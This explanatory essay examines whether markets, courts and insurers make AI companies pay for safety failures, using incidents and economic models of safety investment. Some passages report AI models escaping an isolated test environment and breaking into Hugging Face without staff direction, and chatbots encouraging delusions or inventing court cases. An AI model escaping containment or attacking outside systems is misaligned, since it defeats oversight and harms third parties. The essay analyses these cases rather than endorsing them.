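Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, lost the most. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise soon stopped driverless rides in every city, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi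 business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Compensation and fines were a small part of the damage to Cruise. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, and its known fines came to about $2 million. Most of the damage came from losing permission to operate, partly because of the way Cruise reported the crash. General Motors had other reasons to give up, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash may only have hastened the end of a business that was already losing a great deal of money.

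Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lost part of its market although, by its own account, nobody had been hurt. Its cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. California found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and changed Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026 to keep it off freeways. The order applied only in California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

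Waymo's loss from the freeway pause was limited. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, and that its cars stayed on city streets in all of them. Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. A recall is easier for Waymo than for an ordinary carmaker because it runs its own cars and doesn't have to reach thousands of owners.

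Driverless taxis need a permit in California, so officials there could take away a careless company's permit within weeks, or before anyone was injured. Chatbots generally don't need a permit, so most regulators would have to investigate or sue before they could impose a similar penalty. The government order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market was unusual.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept nearly all of its market after a failure that hurt many more people than the Cruise crash. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January but restored it within weeks. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in stages, at first to paying subscribers.

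On January 6, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably decided earlier, so the announcement shows only that the scandal didn't make them withdraw. The people in the images had no purchases to cancel, and the users who requested the images got what they wanted.

### OpenAI's sales after the break-in

During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and took several days to notice it. If security failures drive business customers away, OpenAI should have lost customers after this one.

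OpenAI's sales grew faster instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for July to September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. According to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), revenue had grown 18% in that previous quarter. At that rate, it would have reached about $8 billion in July to September. Revenue from business customers, who have security teams to assess such risks, doubled.

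Other causes could easily have hidden a loss of customers. 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话* reports that OpenAI added more annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year) in July alone than in the whole second quarter. The public learned of the company's role in the attack only late that month. Executives credited the growth to the new GPT-5.6 models, an agent for businesses and the coding tool Codex. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also cites newer models and business products, and the Straits Times cites steep price cuts as well. If the break-in had cost OpenAI 5% of its sales, the quarter would still have looked excellent.

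Buyers didn't visibly move to Anthropic, the rival best known for safety, though, and Anthropic's own growth slowed in the same quarter. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, named cybersecurity products among the sources of growth, so the attack may have attracted customers by showing what the models could do.

A failure can hurt an AI company's owners through more than lost sales. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes also lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower releases. OpenAI has experienced some of these effects. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that in August the company slowed the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. A few months' lead can win customers in this industry, so the delay may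 have cost OpenAI more than any cancelled contracts, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much.

Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI to compensate it with $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents had done. By July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $100 million in less than a day.

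Other companies faced some of the political trouble too. Perrigo writes that the argument soon turned to open-weight models, because within months attackers will be able to download models as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Nvidia, Meta and many others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. Many of the signers had played no part in the attack, yet they were now defending their own products. Investors seem to have forgiven OpenAI. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in the summer.

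All four cases are famous, so they probably cost more than a typical failure does. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found 9,001 AI incidents in three public databases, recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. Most people have heard of very few of them, and a company can hardly lose its reputation over an incident its customers don't know about.

When someone does pay, it may not be the provider. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes several cases in which lawyers filed documents citing court decisions that an AI tool had made up. In California, two law firms had to pay the other side $31,000. There is a good argument for charging the lawyers, who could have looked the cases up in minutes. But the provider then has a reason to fix the fault only if law firms start choosing tools that invent fewer cases.

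### What share prices can and can't show

Revenue figures come out months after a failure and also reflect everything else that happened in the period. Share prices react within hours, so economists use *event studies*, which compare a company's return around the time of some news with the return they would otherwise have expected. If a company's shares usually move with the market, and they fall 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, economists count a loss of 3%.

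Economists have measured how data breaches affect companies' share prices since the early 2000s. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or about $1.65 billion each, within two days of announcing a security breach. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a smaller fall of about 0.6% for breaches of personal data, which was no longer statistically significant after a few days. For a company worth $1 trillion, even a 0.6% fall is $6 billion, which, if the loss lasts, would pay for a great deal of security work.

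Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) found a clear fall in share prices when attackers had reached confidential information, but no clear effect for other breaches. That fits the earlier finding that buyers care most about their own data.

AI failures are harder to study in this way because neither OpenAI nor xAI was publicly traded when its models failed, and Waymo is a small part of Alphabet. The best-known price reaction came in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

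Investors may have sold because Google seemed to be falling behind, rather than because its product was unreliable, since Microsoft had presented an AI version of its search engine the day before. In that case, the lesson for Google was to hurry. If Anthropic were publicly listed, its share price would give economists a cleaner test, because AI is its whole business. Even then, the price would reflect only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for, so it wouldn't move if a model helped criminals rob pensioners and nobody traced the thefts to the model.

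### How the law can make a company pay

Someone who isn't a company's customer can't take her business elsewhere when its product harms her, but she can sue. *Tort law* lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American tort law would apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

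The usual claim is *negligence*, which requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a calculation from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under that calculation, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $1 million test would have removed a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The expected harm is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so a company that skipped the test was probably negligent. Courts also consider industry practice, and usually treat a failure to follow common safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

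Under *strict liability*, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the courts could conceivably extend it to advanced AI but would be reluctant to do so.

*Product liability* law covers defective goods. It varies by state and combines strict liability with rules closer to negligence. It covers driverless cars, but in 2024 most courts that had considered the question did not treat software alone as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Most claims settle, which compensates some victims but leaves other companies unsure what the law requires.

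van der Merwe and colleagues give an imaginary example of negligence that now looks prophetic. A company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages machines all over the world. They thought the company might well be liable for its poor containment. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, makes a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

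Courts rarely hold a company responsible for harm it could not have foreseen. AI companies have warned for years that models might escape, so they will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen an escape. Liability is less certain when a customer deliberately misuses a model. Some courts might hold the provider liable for weak safeguards, while others might excuse it, as courts have often excused gun manufacturers from paying for shootings.

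Hugging Face also knew that it had been attacked, and it soon became public whose models had done it. Most victims are in a weaker position. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she did, her loss might be too small to justify years in court.

State governments can help with small and scattered harms, because one suit can cover thousands of people who would never sue on their own. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.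 OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry. These cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users and to other people, and OpenAI doesn't yet know what they will cost.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in October. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed such a demand to investors. A subpoena only requires a company to hand over evidence. But the agency's main power here is over unfair or deceptive practices, so if a company advertises its safety, officials can check whether the claim is true. That scrutiny could make companies safer or lead them to promise less.

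In the clearest case of outsiders making an AI company pay, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It paid roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The total was about 15% of Anthropic's revenue for that year, and Sellers reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover it.

The authors had two advantages that most victims of AI lack. Lists of the pirated files showed whose books Anthropic had taken, and copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so they didn't have to prove how much money each of them had lost. The woman with the stolen bank login has no such list, and no law sets minimum damages for what happened to her.

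### Damage larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect damages that a company doesn't have the money to pay, and lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two earlier disasters to suggest how large those damages might be. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. For comparison, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in the funding round before its prospectus.

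Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and a safeguard would halve that chance, lowering it by 0.0005. The safeguard's yearly value to everyone is 0.0005 times the damage, but its value to the company is 0.0005 times either the damage or the company's worth, whichever is smaller.

| Damage from the disaster | Yearly value of the safeguard to everyone | Yearly value of the safeguard to the company |
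|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $62.5 million | $62.5 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $16 trillion | $8 billion | $500 million |

If the safeguard against a $16 trillion disaster costs $2 billion a year, it is well worth the money for society but leaves the company $1.5 billion worse off. A stricter law wouldn't help, because the company already expects to lose everything it owns if the disaster happens.

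The table assumes that victims always win. If they could trace and prove only one disaster in four, the safeguard would be worth $125 million a year to the company in the worst case. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider it unfair or bad for society.

Smaller companies reach the ceiling sooner. A start-up worth $500 million would lose the same amount whether it caused a $500 million accident or a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. The safeguard in the table would be worth $62.5 million a year to society in the case of the larger disaster, but only $250,000 to the start-up. The least valuable companies therefore have the weakest financial reasons to prevent the largest disasters, which is worrying if they can build or download dangerous models.

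Victims would collect less than the company's $1 trillion market value, because most of that value is based on expected future profits, which would vanish along with the company's reputation. The owners would lose the full $1 trillion, so they would still want to avoid the disaster, but there might be little left to pay victims.

The calculation also leaves out executives' personal reasons to be careful. They would lose their jobs and reputations, might go to prison, and could be among the victims. These motives are powerful for someone who believes a disaster is possible, but weaker for someone who is sure that it won't happen or that a rival will cause it anyway.

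### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance could give a company less reason to take care, because the company knows its insurer will pay. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. But the insurer now has a reason to prevent accidents, and it may be better at this than a court that rules years later. It can inspect its customers, make them pay part of each loss, and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them.

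Many insurers would rather not cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims over AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

Insurers are cautious partly because AI losses can all come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops for fires that cost $50,000 each, and one shop in a thousand burns each year. The insurer can expect to pay about $500,000 a year. If it instead covers those shops for AI failures, and they all use the same AI agent, a faulty update that costs each shop $50,000 would leave it with a $500 million bill, perhaps after years of paying nothing. Insurers also have no long record of AI accidents from which to work out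 a fair price.

An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the company that caused it, or with the business that deployed the model. That removes the moral hazard, so the company may take more care, but no insurer will inspect it or reward it for improving.

Anthropic has told investors that the largest losses may be uninsurable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it does fit the figures above, since no insurer could cover losses on the scale of a pandemic.

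Sellers reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. In a catastrophe, an unlimited promise from Anthropic would cover losses only up to the amount Anthropic could pay.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to work out when insurers do more good than harm. He starts with whatever makes companies take too little care before any insurance is involved. They may be unable to pay for the damage they could do, they may be racing their rivals, or they may simply be too optimistic. The larger this shortfall, the more an insurer could improve matters. He then considers whether insurers would really make the effort, and whether it would outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer,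 though it did not fund the research.)

He expects insurers to add little where the risks are small or the accidents involve a company's own product, because customers and courts already push the company to prevent those. Insurers could help most with catastrophes that the market does little to discourage, and he finds that the leading AI companies are a good example. They are in a race, they are often led by confident founders, and each company's safety research would benefit its rivals. One company's disaster could also ruin the reputation they all share.

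Insurers don't always use this potential. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, or helped policyholders hide information that might have been used against them. He therefore doubts that the ordinary market will produce useful cover for AI catastrophes. He proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a *mutual*, a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each company would then pay towards the others' accidents. He would not let a company meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since it would only be inspecting itself.

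Lower premiums alone would give companies little reason to buy expensive safeguards. Suppose the mutual could offer $20 billion of cover. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. A company that halved its risk would save $10 million a year, which would not be enough to persuade it to buy a $2 billion safeguard. The insurer's power would come mainly from being able to refuse cover. If a company could not legally operate without it, the insurer would have much the same power over the company as California had over Cruise.

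### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes a different way to raise the limit. If a company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. He models this on the funds American insurers use to pay a bankrupt insurer's customers.

With five companies worth $1 trillion each, victims of a $16 trillion disaster could in theory claim $5 trillion. That is less than a third of the damage, but it is enough to make the $2 billion safeguard worthwhile for the companies as a group. The safeguard is worth $500 million a year to the company that might cause the disaster, and the same to each of the other four, which would also lose everything. That makes $2.5 billion in total, so if each company paid $400 million towards the safeguard, each would come out $100 million ahead.

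Somebody would have to arrange that, because each company would prefer the other four to pay. Friedman thinks the shared danger would lead companies to watch one another, exchange safety tools and agree on common practices. They know far better than any regulator where to look for problems. He expects antitrust law to allow genuine safety cooperation, but suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. Chatbot subscribers have since sued four AI companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

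The obvious objection is again moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals would help to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the company responsible has spent everything it has, so that it has as much to lose as before. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. He therefore also considers making the rivals pay any costs above a fixed sum and having the company responsible repay them over time.

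Dividing the bill fairly may be harder. Friedman wants riskier companies to owe more, so that each has a reason to become safer, and suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. But these mostly measure a company's size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small one with none, and could lower its share by shrinking but not by taking more care. Rewarding care would require someone to inspect the companies and compare their safeguards.

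The proposal also depends on ordinary liability law working first. If victims can't prove which company caused a disaster, or a court decides it wasn't foreseeable, there are no unpaid damages to share.

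## How much safety a profit-seeking company buys

Even if customers and courts make a company pay for the damage its AI causes, it will leave some faults unfixed. The first few are cheap to find, but later ones cost more and more, until finding the next one would cost the company more than paying for the damage. Safety therefore pays up to a point, and the strong claim depends on where that point lies.

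### When another dollar of safety stops paying

The standard way to calculate how much safety a profit-seeking company buys comes from computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) analyzes how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In one version of their model, spending *z* dollars lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection the money buys.

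Suppose a company expects to lose $400,000 if it adds no security, and that α is 0.00001 and β is 1.

| Spending on security | Expected loss from breaches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $133,000 | $333,000 |

The company does best by spending $100,000. Beyond that, another dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, so the company accepts the remaining $200,000 of expected losses. When β is 1, the best amount to spend is never more than 25% of the original expected loss, the share reached in this example. For the two families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, the limit is about 37%, and the best amount is often much lower.

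Under the second family of formulas, a company may also spend nothing on whatever is hardest to protect. With the same α and a potential loss of $400,000, it spends nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of succeeding, because the information is already fairly safe. It also spends nothing if the chance is above about 70%, because a little money would barely help. An AI agent that obeys nearly any instruction hidden in an email might be in that upper range. Its owner could reasonably decide not to pay for slightly better resistance, even though the agent is very unsafe.

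*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the 37% limit to companies that use AI agents, advising them to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls. That rule is too firm, because Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit holds for other formulas and assumed that attackers don't respond to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The advice on agents is more useful in its warning that a company with no record of what its agents did can't estimate the harm, so it can't know whether it is spending too much or too little.

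### One provider and several deploying companies

The company in Gordon and Loeb's model protects only itself, whereas a provider and a deploying company can both make an AI product safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

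The model has four steps.

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Only the agencies bear the consequences of accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider has no liability and no reputation to lose, but it still has a reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

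The fee depends on what each side would lose without a deal. Suppose an agency would gain $400,000 from using the model, after subtracting accident losses, its own safety spending and the cost of running the model. If the provider has three-quarters of the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it gets $300,000 of that gain and the agency keeps $100,000. Each agency bargains separately and takes the other agencies' fees as given.

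### How much the deploying company adds

At the third step, each agency buys this much safety training of its own:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- *k* is the amount of safety training the agency buys, measured in units of training data.
- *k_m* is the total amount of safety it wants, whoever supplies it.
- *n* is the provider's amount of safety training, including a baseline of 1 for the model as it comes.
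- *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's own work, so *n^ρ* is what the provider's training is worth to the agency.
- *b* is the accident cost, for each unit of the agency's output, that safety training can remove.
- *A* is how much profit the agency loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one.
- *λ* is the price of one unit of the agency's own safety training.
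- *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

The "max" means that the agency buys nothing if the provider already supplies as much as it wants.

If total safety is *s* units, accidents cost the agency *bA*/*s*^β, which has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's first formula. Suppose β is 1, *bA* is 10,000 and λ is 1, with money in thousands of dollars.

| Total safety | Cost of accidents | Cost of the training | Total cost |
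|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 units | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 units | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The agency wants 100 units, which is the square root of 10,000. The next unit would cost 1 and save only 0.99.

If the provider's training is worth 60 units to an agency that wants 100 units of safety, the agency buys the other 40. If the provider then improves its training to 80 units, the agency buys only 20, and customers get the same safety as before. The total rises only once the provider supplies more than 100 units. A provider can therefore truthfully advertise a safer model without the agencies' customers being any safer, because the agencies use the improvement to cut their own spending on safety.

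### When the company bears only part of the harm

So far the agency has paid for all the harm. Suppose instead that the 10,000 covers only a quarter of the harm, and the rest falls on customers who never complain or on people outside the deal. Counting all the harm would change the 10,000 in the formula to 40,000, and the square root of 40,000 is 200. The agency still buys only 100 units, half of what would be best for everyone together.

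The shortfall depends on how much of the harm the company bears. The table keeps the total harm at 40,000 and changes only the company's share.

| Share of harm the company bears | Safety it chooses | Harm that remains | Harm plus cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 units | 200 | 400 |
| Half | 141 units | 283 | 424 |
| A quarter | 100 units | 400 | 500 |
| 1% | 20 units | 2,000 | 2,020 |

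A company that pays for half the harm comes fairly close to the best result, with a total cost only 6% above the minimum. This supports the commercial case for ordinary accidents, where complaints and refunds bring much of the damage back to the company. When a model helps criminals rob strangers, the company may pay for less than 1% of the harm, and even at 1% the total cost is five times the minimum.

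Gordon and colleagues later extended the original security model to include losses to other people. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports their finding that counting these losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their value. So even a company that cared about strangers as much as about itself would not try to prevent every harm to them.

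Tsoy adds that safer AI lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more, and more sales bring more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. If these accidents cause most of the harm to customers, taking that harm into account can lower the best amount of safety training, because the main way to reduce it is to use the AI less.

### How competition among deploying companies changes spending

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are worth as much to the agency as any others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer switches agencies. Each agency therefore buys more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

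When four agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), half of what an agency gains by cutting its costs comes at its rivals' expense. Each agency wants 100 units of safety, but about 71 would maximize the industry's profit, so rivalry adds about 40% to the safety each agency wants. This is a version of the race to the top, but it happens among the companies that use the model, and they don't need to care about safety to take part.

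The extra spending is "too much" only from the owners' point of view. Tsoy also calculates the best amount for what he calls market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus the benefit customers get from the service. For the same four agencies, that amount is about 106 units, so they spend slightly too little. If their services were almost identical (0.9 on the scale), the best amount would be about 91, and they would spend slightly too much. Market welfare does not directly count harm to customers that the companies don't pay for, so the right amount for the public could be much higher.

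Competition also reduces each agency's sales and profits, which leaves it less to protect. In the model, adding a fifth or sixth agency lowers how much safety each one wants. But more agencies also mean more customers for the provider's safety training. With enough agencies, the provider may supply so much of this training that they stop buying any safety of their own.

### Why the provider may spend too little

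An AI provider can often make a product safer at lower cost than the agencies that use it can, because the provider trains the model once for everyone. It may still spend too little on safety, because part of the benefit goes to the agencies.

Suppose the four agencies pay subscriptions, and the provider has three-quarters of the bargaining power. One unit of the provider's general safety training costs $25, compared with $1,000 for a unit of an agency's own. If ρ is ½, the provider's training is worth the square root of its amount, so 3,600 units are worth 60 to each agency, and 6,400 units are worth 80.

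Going from 60 to 80 would cost the provider $70,000 (2,800 × $25). Each of the four agencies would save $20,000 on its own training, for a total of $80,000, so the improvement is worth making. But the provider could raise its fees by only three-quarters of that total, or $60,000. It would lose $10,000, so it stays at 60.

The agencies could solve the problem by agreeing to contribute another $10,000 or more between them. In the model they don't, because each bargains alone and only after the provider has decided how much to spend. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and tax the companies that benefit.

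In this example, the product is just as safe despite the provider's caution with money, because the agencies bring the total up to 100 units, though at a higher price than necessary. A small agency that can't train a model would have to accept the provider's 60 units. Many businesses that use AI are probably in that position.

How the provider charges also affects how much safety it supplies. If it charges by the *token*, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, the fee raises the agencies' cost of serving each extra customer, and they lose more from the fee than the provider gains. The provider then collects less of the benefit from its safety work, so it supplies about 53 units of safety instead of 60.

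Making the provider liable for accidents might not increase safety. Tsoy considers a law that moves part of the deploying companies' existing liability to the provider. The provider raises its fees to match, and the amount of safety doesn't change. If so, it hardly matters whether a law firm or its AI provider pays for invented court cases, as long as one of them does. But Tsoy assumes that the two sides also bargain over how much safety the deploying company buys, and a small law firm that accepts a provider's standard terms doesn't negotiate this.

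Adding to the agencies' existing liability makes each accident more expensive, which raises spending on safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which lowers that spending. Safety spending rises overall if training can prevent most of the accidents.

### What the model leaves out

Both models exclude catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb say theirs is not meant for losses on that scale, and Tsoy considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. A company has little evidence of how much each extra dollar reduces the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened.

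*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes the risk of catastrophe in its model of a lab that divides its computing power among making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. If development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would lower the chance to 51%. If the chance started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. These starting figures are assumptions, and in the model a regulator chooses how to divide the computing power. A company that made the same choice would lose sales immediately, while most of the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing.

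Tsoy also rules out disruptive change by assuming that the AI gives each agency a cost advantage too small to drive a rival out of business. Real companies may believe that being first will win them most of the market, in which case a few months' delay could cost them more than all the accidents they expect.

The provider in the main model has no rivals. Tsoy argues that competing providers would charge lower fees but still spend the same amount on safety, as long as customers find it hard to switch. An appendix sketches this case but doesn't include a race to release the next AI model first.

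Some of Tsoy's assumptions are more favourable to the commercial case than the evidence is. Tsoy assumes that the agencies know how safe the provider's AI is before they agree on a fee. If they couldn't tell, as in Akerlof's market, the provider couldn't charge for safety and would have no reason to supply it. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, but Moonshot's cuts to Kimi's hacking skills made it less useful to some honest customers.

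Finally, Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Under this assumption, minimum standards never reduce safety in the model, though they can in an earlier one by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari. Very strict rules could still lead companies not to offer or use AI at all.

### What AI companies spend on safety

Public figures on how much companies put into safety are scarce. The clearest is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

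Nobody can turn the 6% into a safety budget, because it covers only one week and leaves out salaries and the compute that serves customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September, but that total covers more than research, so 6% of it would not be the safety budget. The 6% also doesn't show whether Anthropic spends too little. Gordon and Loeb's 37% can't settle that, because it is a share of expected losses, and nobody outside the company knows what losses it expects.

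The figure also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a coding agent not to delete the wrong files makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count that work as safety or as commercial development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its compute by purpose and publish the totals. They warn that companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme, and suggest stronger audits. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures.

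Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into safety and other subjects. Such a count can show what the companies choose to publish, but it gives a cheap safety paper the same weight as an expensive one and leaves out secret work on new models. The analysis warns against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two, because the titles came from different kinds of lists.

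Even a perfectly accurate figure for Anthropic wouldn't show how much safety a purely profit-seeking company would buy, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety. If he is right, some of the 6% may be spending that the market would not reward.

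After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. OpenAI says the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that it won't bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

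OpenAI's response fits the idea that a company invests more in safety when it expects failures to cost it more. It doesn't fit Tsoy's account of why providers invest, since OpenAI isn't charging for the monitoring and presumably wants to avoid losses of its own. But besides the break-in, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI might have slowed down for that reason even if the attack on Hugging Face had cost it nothing.

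## Whether competition punishes caution

The provider in Tsoy's main model can spend as long as it likes on safety training because no rival is about to release a better AI. But real providers may lose customers to a rival while they finish their tests. Premise 4 is that competition still allows providers to do enough safety work.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two providers are each about to release a new model. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or be fast and skip them. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars.

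| | The rival is careful | The rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **The company is careful** | It earns 10, and so does the rival | It earns 2, and the rival earns 14 |
| **The company is fast** | It earns 14, and the rival earns 2 | It earns 5, and so does the rival |

If the company expects its rival to be careful, it earns 14 by being fast and 10 by being careful. If it expects its rival to be fast, it earns 5 by being fast and 2 by being careful. Speed pays better either way. The rival faces the same figures, so both companies skip their tests and earn 5 each, when they could have earned 10 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei told Perrigo he wanted to remove from the industry. The companies can reach this outcome without being reckless, and both may wish that everyone would test more.

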